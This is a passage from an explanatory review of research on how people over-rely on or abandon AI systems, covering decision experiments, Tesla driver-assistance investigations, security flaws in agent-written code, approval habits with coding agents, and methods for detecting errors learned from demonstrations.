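| Agreed with the agent's, and she kept it | 60 | 8 |
| Differed, and she switched to the agent's | 16 | 6 |
| Differed, and she kept her own | 4 | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of her own mistakes that she corrects when the agent is right, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her own right decisions that she keeps when the agent is wrong, which is 6 of 12, or 50%. She abandoned a right decision to follow the agent in only six of the table's 14 cases of over-reliance. In the other eight, she had made the same mistake herself.

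Raees and Papangelis give another formula in their appendix, which divides the six right decisions she abandoned by all 32 initial disagreements. This puts her over-reliance at 19%, although her behaviour is the same. Over-reliance figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known lines of research, both older than today's chatbots, seem to disagree about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much.

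In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were were less likely to choose the model, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

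*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a partial remedy. People were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, so a small amount of control seems to be enough.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated a number, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured its influence with the weight of advice:

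$$w = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

If someone guesses €1,000 for a repair, receives advice of €1,500 and settles on €1,200, the weight given to the advice is 200/500, or 0.4. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, apparently by mistake. People gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

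The main difference between the studies is probably whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without seeing any, and people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were also more willing to use the model if they hadn't seen its errors. Logg and colleagues' participants also had more control, because they could move part of the way towards the advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' first participants had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them.

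These results fit the hypothesis that the same user may over-rely on a system at first and abandon it after a visible mistake. But they come from different people doing different tasks, and nobody followed a participant from over-reliance to abandonment. In the aversion experiments, the model was also still the better choice after its errors, so dropping it was a mistake. If the bookkeeper's agent approves the roofing invoice, she learns something true about how it handles unfamiliar invoices, and she would overreact only if she stopped using it for stationery invoices as well.

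### Whether people and AI do better together

Alone, the bookkeeper would have got 72 invoices right and the agent 80, so their joint score of 82 is better than either. This seems unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

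On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people without AI but worse than the better partner alone, which was often the AI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) overstates this result by describing the combinations as worse than either alone. The bookkeeper and her agent would show the same pattern as the average if, in the cases where the agent was wrong, she gave up nine of her 12 right decisions instead of six. Their joint score would then be 79, better than her 72 but worse than the agent's 80.

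Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI led to losses mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and to gains in tasks where they created something. The combinations also tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A plausible reason is that deciding when to overrule an AI takes much of the same skill as doing the task, so a person who is worse at the task will often overrule the AI when it is right.

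Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, but a newer one had a similar result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to assess ten medical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary sources of information. Over-reliance can't fully explain this, because people who accepted good answers would have done about as well as the models. Some of the loss must come from the conversation, for example because users leave out a symptom or overlook the right suggestion.

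### Explanations, evidence and warnings

Explaining AI answers to help people judge them has had disappointing results. Raees and Papangelis list several experiments in which explanations based on similar examples or important features had no effect on appropriate reliance. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong ones.

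The likely reason is the effort of checking. A source gives the user something to compare with the answer, whereas an explanation may only make the answer sound complete. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made spotting a wrong answer much easier than solving the maze. This suggests that designers should ask how much checking time an explanation saves a sceptical user.

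Users also have to look at the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links that an AI supplied. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that they could open with one click on the same page. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third got neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

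| | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People clearly distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, and the explanations didn't significantly affect how well they did so. Only three people opened none of the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made up for differences between the explanations. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. People who got an explanation read less of the evidence. That did no measurable harm here, but it could be dangerous if an explanation misdescribes its sources.

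The option to "do more research" also makes these people look more careful than they might be at work, because they could choose it without having to do the research. Warren and colleagues added it after people in a pilot concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI.

Participants used 63% of the verdicts that came with a high certainty score and 47% of those with a low one, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. Expressed uncertainty can help only if it matches how often the system is wrong, and with language models it often doesn't. This may be why results on showing uncertainty are mixed. In some experiments, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance, while Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect.

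General warnings are the easiest measure to use and among the least effective. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. Cabrera and colleagues found that they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For the bookkeeper, a useful notice would be "this agent has been shown only invoices from one supplier, none above €90". Software could write that notice from her recordings, but she might stop reading it.

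### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or click to ask for it. These three designs reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, although people still accepted some wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, even though people who enjoy it may need the help least.

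Raees and Papangelis count such designs among the few measures with a positive effect. However, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, warn that they can cause under-reliance and add mental effort. If deciding first cut the bookkeeper's over-reliance from 70% to 50%, she would get four more invoices right. But if it also raised her under-reliance from 5% to 10%, she would get four others wrong, leaving her no better off. An experiment that reported only over-reliance would count this as a success. Of the 22 studies in the review, 13 measure over-reliance and only eight measure under-reliance.

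Most of the 22 studies measure reliance by having people decide before they see the AI's answer. If deciding first reduces over-reliance, these studies probably underestimate how often people accept wrong answers from products that show the answer immediately.

If the bookkeeper has to code every invoice herself before she sees the agent's proposal, the agent saves her no work. Having users decide first makes sense for a few important cases, or for a few users who need it.

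### Finding the people who over-rely

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to quickly identify users who over-rely on AI. Participants played a doctor with 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible, solving a logic puzzle for each one. The AI's recommendation appeared either before or after the participant's first decision. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong on some "probe questions" and checked who followed it.

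One study split participants into two halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. Two well-chosen probe questions predicted which half a person would belong to on later puzzles with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, the software used two probe questions to adapt its help to each person. For example, it avoided showing over-reliers a recommendation when the AI was uncertain. Adapting the help improved over-reliers' accuracy. The other participants did about equally well whatever help they got, probably because they checked the recommendations anyway.

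The over-reliers also reported less effort and less time pressure than the others, so the probes may partly measure how much someone cared that day about the task, which was to treat imaginary aliens. Swaroop and colleagues expect over-reliance to vary with the task and the day, so the probes would have to be repeated. A firm using them at work would also need realistic wrong answers that do no harm, and a way to withdraw them before anyone acts on them. The aversion experiments suggest that a user who catches a planted error without knowing it was a test may trust the system less afterwards.

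A less intrusive method is to watch how people work. Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who completed a quiz, a summary and a travel plan using a chatbot whose responses contained plausible errors planted by the researchers. People whose final work contained fewer of these errors read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. Those with more errors tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's text. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false information.

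These are correlations, so forcing someone to read the task for longer might not help. The researchers also set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot, which left less time for checking. Still, software could detect unedited copying in time to intervene.

### Who checks, and whether a warm tone matters

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examined whether people check a chatbot's answers when they can use any other source. It gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Excluding AI tools and AI summaries, 82 people opened other pages on all six questions and 63 did so on none.

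The question had almost no influence on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. People who trusted chatbots more in general opened fewer outside sources. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect of people who check less. Others rejected correct answers because they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot.

Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, but opening ordinary web pages was not. I wouldn't conclude from this that web searches are useless, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with conflicting sources online and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A search could easily lead people back to the same mistake.

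They also tested the chatbot's tone. Half the participants got neutral answers, and the others got the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening that praised the question. Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked, but when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm ($p = 0.030$).

Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect on over-reliance, but the estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right, and just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). Warmth may therefore make people more agreeable in general without making them worse at recognising errors, and it didn't significantly reduce their accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong. The evidence for any effect is also fairly weak, because the researchers tested many relationships and this one would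 not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. However, participants rated even the neutral chatbot as rather warm, so a colder one might have produced a clearer difference.

This study probably underestimates how much people over-rely on the chatbot overall. To remove careless participants, the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. That rule is reasonable for a survey, but it would also exclude the people who over-rely most.

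### Overseeing agents that use a computer

Someone who supervises an agent has to judge a series of actions as well as an answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on this, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action and screenshots. The user can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve steps that the agent can't undo.

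In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit a technical fault, they and the agent got one of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 tuna recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an annual aquarium pass. Participants found the action log long and repetitive. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that three items had gone into the basket, although only two had.

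The second study compared three shorter summaries of a finished task. People found the most errors with a summary built around a specification of the task and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent can choose the right page and then misread it.

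For the third study, the researchers built an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report differences as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two means measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy in judging the agent's answer | 0.18 |
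| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 |

People found errors faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 people, the results are compatible with a moderate improvement or a moderate decline in accuracy. The increase in confidence is less certain than its size suggests, because it comes only from cases where someone missed an error. It is still worrying, since a confident user has little reason to look again. If the bookkeeper's agent listed "supplier identified, amount copied, cost code assigned" beside the roofing invoice, every line could be true even though the list omitted the director's signature.

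Better models won't remove the need for this kind of review. While the agent was working, participants often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result, so no instructions given at the start would have been complete.

### When the user taught the system

These experiments show fairly convincingly that people accept many wrong answers from AI and that explanations alone don't reliably prevent this. They are weaker evidence about people who have trained an agent on their own work, because most participants hadn't taught the AI anything. The small chair-assembly study described earlier is a rare exception.

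Teachers may be more alert to what they didn't teach, but teaching could also make errors harder for them to see. A person who decides before seeing the AI's output can catch only the errors on which she and the AI disagree. An agent that has copied her habits will tend to repeat her mistakes, so more cases would fall into the table's row of shared mistakes. If she always uses the wrong code for printer ink, she will approve the same wrong code from the agent, however carefully she checks it by her own standards. A colleague who didn't record any of the demonstrations might be a better reviewer.

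Like the studies of teaching, these experiments were short. The alien puzzles took 20 minutes, the fact-checking experiment about 30, and Liu and colleagues' three tasks about an hour and a half. Raees and Papangelis note that most research measures single interactions rather than how reliance develops. In the experiments by Warren and Yazan, the AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw errors far more often than the user of a system that fails on one invoice in 100.

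## Records and surveys of driving systems and coding assistants in use

Drivers and programmers use AI products for months and can lose money or lives when they miss an error, unlike the participants in short experiments on reliance. Regulators and companies have collected records of this use. But nobody planted the errors in these records, so it's often unclear how many errors there were or how many of them users caught.

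### Drivers who relied too much on Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, and steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise both functions constantly.

From June 2022 to April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined whether Autopilot weakened that supervision. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2024), covers about two million cars and 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

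| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, although an attentive driver would have had time to respond | 211 |
| The driver switched off the steering function by accident and the car left the road | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

The 211 frontal crashes are the clearest cases of over-reliance, because the car was heading for something and the driver didn't stop it in time. In the 111 crashes after an accidental switch-off, the drivers presumably thought the car was still steering. Many experiments on reliance can't detect this mistake, because participants always know whether they are looking at an AI's answer.

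NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. It blamed the system's design, which encouraged confidence by being easy to switch on and taking over much of the driving, but did too little to make sure that drivers paid attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all models with any version of Autopilot, to improve the warnings and reduce confusion about which functions were on. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

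The findings are good evidence that over-reliance on Autopilot happened and had serious consequences, but they can't show how common it was. If Autopilot headed for an obstacle 105,500 times and drivers failed to respond once in 500 times, there would be 211 crashes. There would also be 211 if it did so only 422 times and drivers failed to respond half the time. Drivers would be far more attentive in the first case, but investigators couldn't tell the two cases apart from crash records alone. They would also need a count of the times when drivers took over successfully.

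The report also doesn't compare these drivers with similar people driving without Autopilot, so it can't show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less frequent overall. It contains almost no information about abandonment, because someone who had stopped using Autopilot could appear only among the crashes that NHTSA set aside.

The report also does not describe how Tesla trained Autopilot. It is evidence about how people supervise an automated system, whether or not that system learned from demonstrations.

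### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is a more ambitious Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after collecting reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and that reported incidents rose from 58 to 62 by December. Regulators gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer their questions. The violations seem to happen most often at intersections, but NHTSA is also looking at other places, such as railway crossings.

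Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. According to regulators, many drivers who had accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Both could be true, because a general instruction to stay alert doesn't let drivers know when the next error will come.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into crashes in which FSD was on and visibility was poor, starting with four reported cases. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the main issue is whether the software can detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver in time. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency found that FSD had failed to warn drivers when sun glare or fog blinded the cameras. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and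 Electrek describes it as the step that usually comes before a recall.

These failures are dangerous because a supervising driver may assume the system is working properly when it gives no warning. If the software can't detect that its cameras are blinded, the lack of a warning is weak evidence that it is working. The confidence display in the chair-assembly study had a similar weakness.

In October 2026 NHTSA also opened a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis, which allegedly exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected. The petition's evidence includes three links to videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

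Reports of deaths have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's own data indicated that driver assistance was on. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from federal records. The fact that driver assistance was on doesn't show that it caused a crash. Both articles note that the public records are redacted. Outsiders therefore can't repeat analyses like NHTSA's of Autopilot, such as judging whether an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

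### Whether the cars copied bad habits

Some of the alleged faults look like human habits. People run red lights and speed past schools, so a policy trained on their driving could learn to do the same. But a car might also run a red light because it misread the signal, or speed past a school because its system hadn't registered the lower limit. NHTSA's complaint counts don't distinguish between these causes.

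A driving system that rolls slowly through stop signs may have copied the habit from human drivers or failed to recognise the sign. A copied habit should appear mainly where people do the same, for example at empty junctions with a clear view. Recognition failures should be more common where the sign is dirty or half hidden. An investigator could compare cars and people at the same junctions. Better still, the developer could train one policy on all the recordings and another on recordings in which every driver stops fully, then count each policy's rolling stops.

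Removing recordings of unwanted behaviour may not stop a system from learning it. In Dixit's experiment on language models, removing the harmful steps from the training records hardly changed the model's behaviour. A driver who rolls through stop signs may also approach them faster, and that approach could remain in the recordings after the developer cuts the final seconds.

### Security flaws in code written by agents

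Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run commands. They learned partly from code that people wrote, including its security flaws. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 real sessions with such agents from more than 700 public software projects. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and who wrote each line of the finished code.

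The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, before and after each commit (a set of changes a developer saved to the project).

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Security problems added per 1,000 lines | Security problems fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The person and the agent | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
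| The agent, more than 99% of it | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Developers call the last of these "vibe coding". Its share of sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. It introduced well-known problems such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field.

Agents may well have learned such flaws from human code, but these figures aren't enough to show it. Copying these developers alone wouldn't explain a rate almost four times theirs. The agents learned from other people's code, which may have been worse. They may also have made new mistakes because they didn't understand the project, or because the user asked for something quick.

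The comparison between people and agents also has a problem. Baumann and colleagues give an overall rate of 0.13 new problems per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for people alone. If this is an average over the same commits, vibe coding produced at most about 6% of the added lines despite making up 41% of the sessions, so the commits without agent code must have been far larger. Some may have contained big blocks of pasted or automatically generated text, which would make the human rate per line look low. People may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of software, such as websites, where there are more ways to introduce these flaws.

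A fairer test would give people and agents the same tasks and have experts confirm the flaws, since Semgrep can raise false alarms. To test whether the model copies flaws from its training code, researchers would also have to vary the number of flaws in that code and see whether the model's flaw rate rises and falls with it.

Flaws in code written with an AI assistant matter more if users don't look for them. Baumann and colleagues cite a study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code and were more confident that their code was secure.

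### How often people approve or interrupt an agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision varied with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is the work that the agent does in response to one message.)

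Anthropic suggests that users keep supervising the agent as they gain experience, but move from checking each action in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The records are consistent with this explanation, but also with less reassuring ones.

Users who have switched off approvals can object during the work only by interrupting, because the agent no longer asks them to approve actions. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean more attention. Interruptions also don't always correct a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

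The data also leave out people who stopped using the agent, which can make users seem to become less cautious over time. Suppose 20 of 100 new users run the agent without approvals and 80 approve every action. If 50 of the cautious users quit, 20 of the remaining 50 run it without approvals. The share has doubled from 20% to 40%, although none of the remaining users changed their behaviour. This is an extreme example, but the 750-session users are clearly unusual. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would show how many became less cautious.

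A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Whether those users were careless depends partly on how many requests were dangerous. If ten requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% rejects 30, which could include all ten dangerous requests or none.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see how many people would catch it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, so their over-reliance on that request, as defined for the bookkeeper, was 86%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

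This is some of the best evidence that repeated approval becomes a habit. But the testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. They also knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The decline within sessions is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, people with long sessions may have been less attentive from the start.

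Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which became the default for several subscription types on 14 August 2026. An earlier finding that experienced users supervise well and a later one that people approve requests without reading them both support giving the agent more freedom. The two findings could both be true, but an independent study of the same behaviour would help. Records from after the change will also be difficult to compare with older ones, because most of these users no longer have to choose to run the agent without manual approval.

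### Checking actions and checking results

People seem to accept an agent's plans and results much less readily than its individual actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed, or about 50% if interruptions are included.

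Plans are easier to read than a long series of technical commands, and users have fewer of them to review. The bookkeeper might click "approve" on her fortieth invoice without reading it but still object to a written plan to approve every invoice from any supplier. Rejecting a plan can also be a normal way to ask for changes, so the 39% shouldn't be read as a count of errors users caught.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. The share was 56% when the person also wrote code and 65% in vibe coding, where the person wrote almost none. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher share could mean either better code or less scrutiny. The higher rate of security problems in vibe coding makes less scrutiny more plausible, although other differences between the projects could explain both results.

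These figures measure objections and deletions, not errors. A developer might delete working code after changing her mind, or keep code that contains a flaw. Baumann and colleagues also used language models to identify corrections and rate success, after checking the models' labels against people's. The users they studied had agreed to share their sessions publicly, so they may have been more experienced than other users, or more careful about what they asked.

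Checking only the results works reasonably well for software because a programmer can often run the code and undo a change. Anthropic warns that users may be slower to stop approving each action in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. A bookkeeper has the further problem that finding a mistake after an agent has paid a contractor may not get the money back. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. It would be sensible to concentrate human approval on those actions, especially if people stop reading requests after the first 50.

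An agent could also help by asking when it isn't sure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often as tasks became more complex, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted it. The two studies cover different periods and groups of users, so it's hard to say which better describes ordinary use.

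### What developers say about their own reliance

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries about their use of language models. Most said they wouldn't be comfortable putting a model's code into a live product without human review. About half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, though senior professionals did so less.

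Asked how they would work without these tools, 45 respondents described slower or less efficient work and 35 expected little or no effect. Another 19 gave answers that the researchers associated with over-reliance, such as waiting until the model was available again.

"Over-reliance" has a broader meaning in the survey than in the experiments. Asking a model before a colleague may be a bad habit, but it's over-reliance in the narrower sense only if the person then accepts a wrong answer. Nobody checked whether the answers the developers got were right. Their preference for a model could be reasonable if it usually answers simple questions correctly and they save the hard ones for colleagues.

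Some of the survey's answers are also hard to reconcile. For most of the ten questions about addiction-like behaviour, more than half of the participants chose "often" or "very often". One of these questions was about planning to rely less on language models but failing to do so. In their written answers, however, few people described losing control or being unable to work. de Souza Santos and colleagues give more weight to the written answers. That seems right, because a person can tick "often" down a list without thinking much about each question, although the researchers did remove answers with obvious patterns.

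Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips requests for permission. This figure cannot be compared directly with what the survey respondents say about human review, because it comes from different people and because a developer can let an agent work without asking permission and still read all the code before releasing it. To measure the gap between what developers report and what they do, researchers would have to survey and record the same developers, and check whether they opened the changed files before release.

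The survey doesn't show how common these habits are among developers in general. The researchers recruited mainly through an online platform, didn't aim for a representative sample, and accepted only people who had used language models at work, which excluded those who had refused to use them. Former users could take part, but the results don't report them separately.

### People who give up

Most of these studies don't follow individual users, so they provide little evidence about abandonment. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It counted a session as abandoned if it ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, then failed and produced no code. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

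Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who has never written code can count as an expert if she knows which rules a program must follow and notices when it breaks one. The bookkeeper may therefore be able to explain why a roofing invoice needs different treatment and continue, where someone who didn't know the accounts would give up.

However, a model judged each person's expertise from the same conversation it used to judge success, based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A knowledgeable person having a bad session might therefore look like a novice, which would exaggerate the link between inexperience and failure. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, but that doesn't remove this problem.

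Someone who abandons a failed session may start a better one five minutes later, so abandoning a session does not necessarily mean abandoning the product. The sample averages about 1.7 sessions per person, too few to show who came back.

Missing sessions can also make a product look better than it is. The average success score in SWE-chat is 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without being recorded, and each would have scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. If the missing share were 30%, it would be 51.2. They don't claim that either figure is correct.

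Companies with account records could study this directly. They could find users who had given an agent increasing freedom, identify the first serious error each one encountered, and check whether these users were less likely to be using the agent a month later than similar users who had encountered no such error. They could also check whether those who stayed withdrew approval only for the kind of task that had failed or for every task. The bookkeeper, for example, might stop giving the agent roofing invoices or might switch it off.

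## Tests of methods that detect and correct learned errors

Catching errors earlier would help both users who abandon an agent after a serious error and users who never notice the error. Researchers have tested methods that detect or correct errors before a system is deployed, while it is working, or after it has failed. These methods catch different errors and require different amounts of human work.

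### Checking whether the demonstrations are enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot itself estimate whether it has seen enough. It uses Bayes' rule to give a probability to each reward that might explain the demonstrations. It then works out how badly its current policy would do if that reward were the true one. One way to measure this is the share of the possible value that the policy loses:

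$$\ell(R) = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}.$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best achievable value under reward $R$, $V^{\pi}_R$ is the value of the robot's policy, and $V^{\text{random}}_R$ is the value of acting at random. A loss of 0 means the policy is perfect for that reward, and a loss of 1 means it is no better than chance. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once there is, say, a 95% probability that the loss is below a chosen limit.

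Suppose the bookkeeper's agent approves everything. It assigns a 60% probability to the goal of clearing the inbox, under which its loss is 0, and 40% to the goal of respecting the spending rules, under which its loss is, say, 0.3. The average loss is only 0.12, but there is a 40% chance that the loss is 0.3, so the agent asks for more demonstrations. If the bookkeeper then forwards one large invoice to the director, the probability of the inbox goal might drop to 2%. The agent would switch to following the spending rules, and the test would pass.

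This depends on the agent considering large invoices. If its list of goals leaves out the spending rules, or its model of the job includes only stationery invoices, the loss is zero under every goal, so five recordings count as enough. Trinh and colleagues report a user study in which robots reached the performance users wanted without needing too many demonstrations or perfect ones, but no test of this kind can detect a goal that the robot cannot represent.

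### Having teachers mark what matters

Teachers can point out what they are paying attention to without waiting for the robot to ask. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl is always beside the cup. The paper uses linear regression to show why more demonstrations of the same kind don't help.

Suppose the cup is at position $c$ on a counter, measured in centimetres, and the bowl is always 10 cm to its left, at $b = c - 10$. The rules "move to $c$" and "move to $b + 10$" both fit every demonstration, and so does any mixture of the two. If the cup is later at 40 and the bowl at 70, the first rule sends the gripper to 40 and the second sends it to 80. An equal mixture sends it to 60, where there is no object.

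In general, let $Z$ be a table with one row of inputs for each recorded moment, $W^*$ the person's true weights and $U = ZW^*$ the recorded actions. If the inputs are tied together so that $ZV = 0$ for some $V$ other than zero, then

$$Z(W^* + V) = ZW^* = U,$$

and the wrong weights $W^* + V$ fit perfectly. They also work in use as long as the bowl stays beside the cup. Once it moves, $ZV$ is no longer zero and the robot's actions change.

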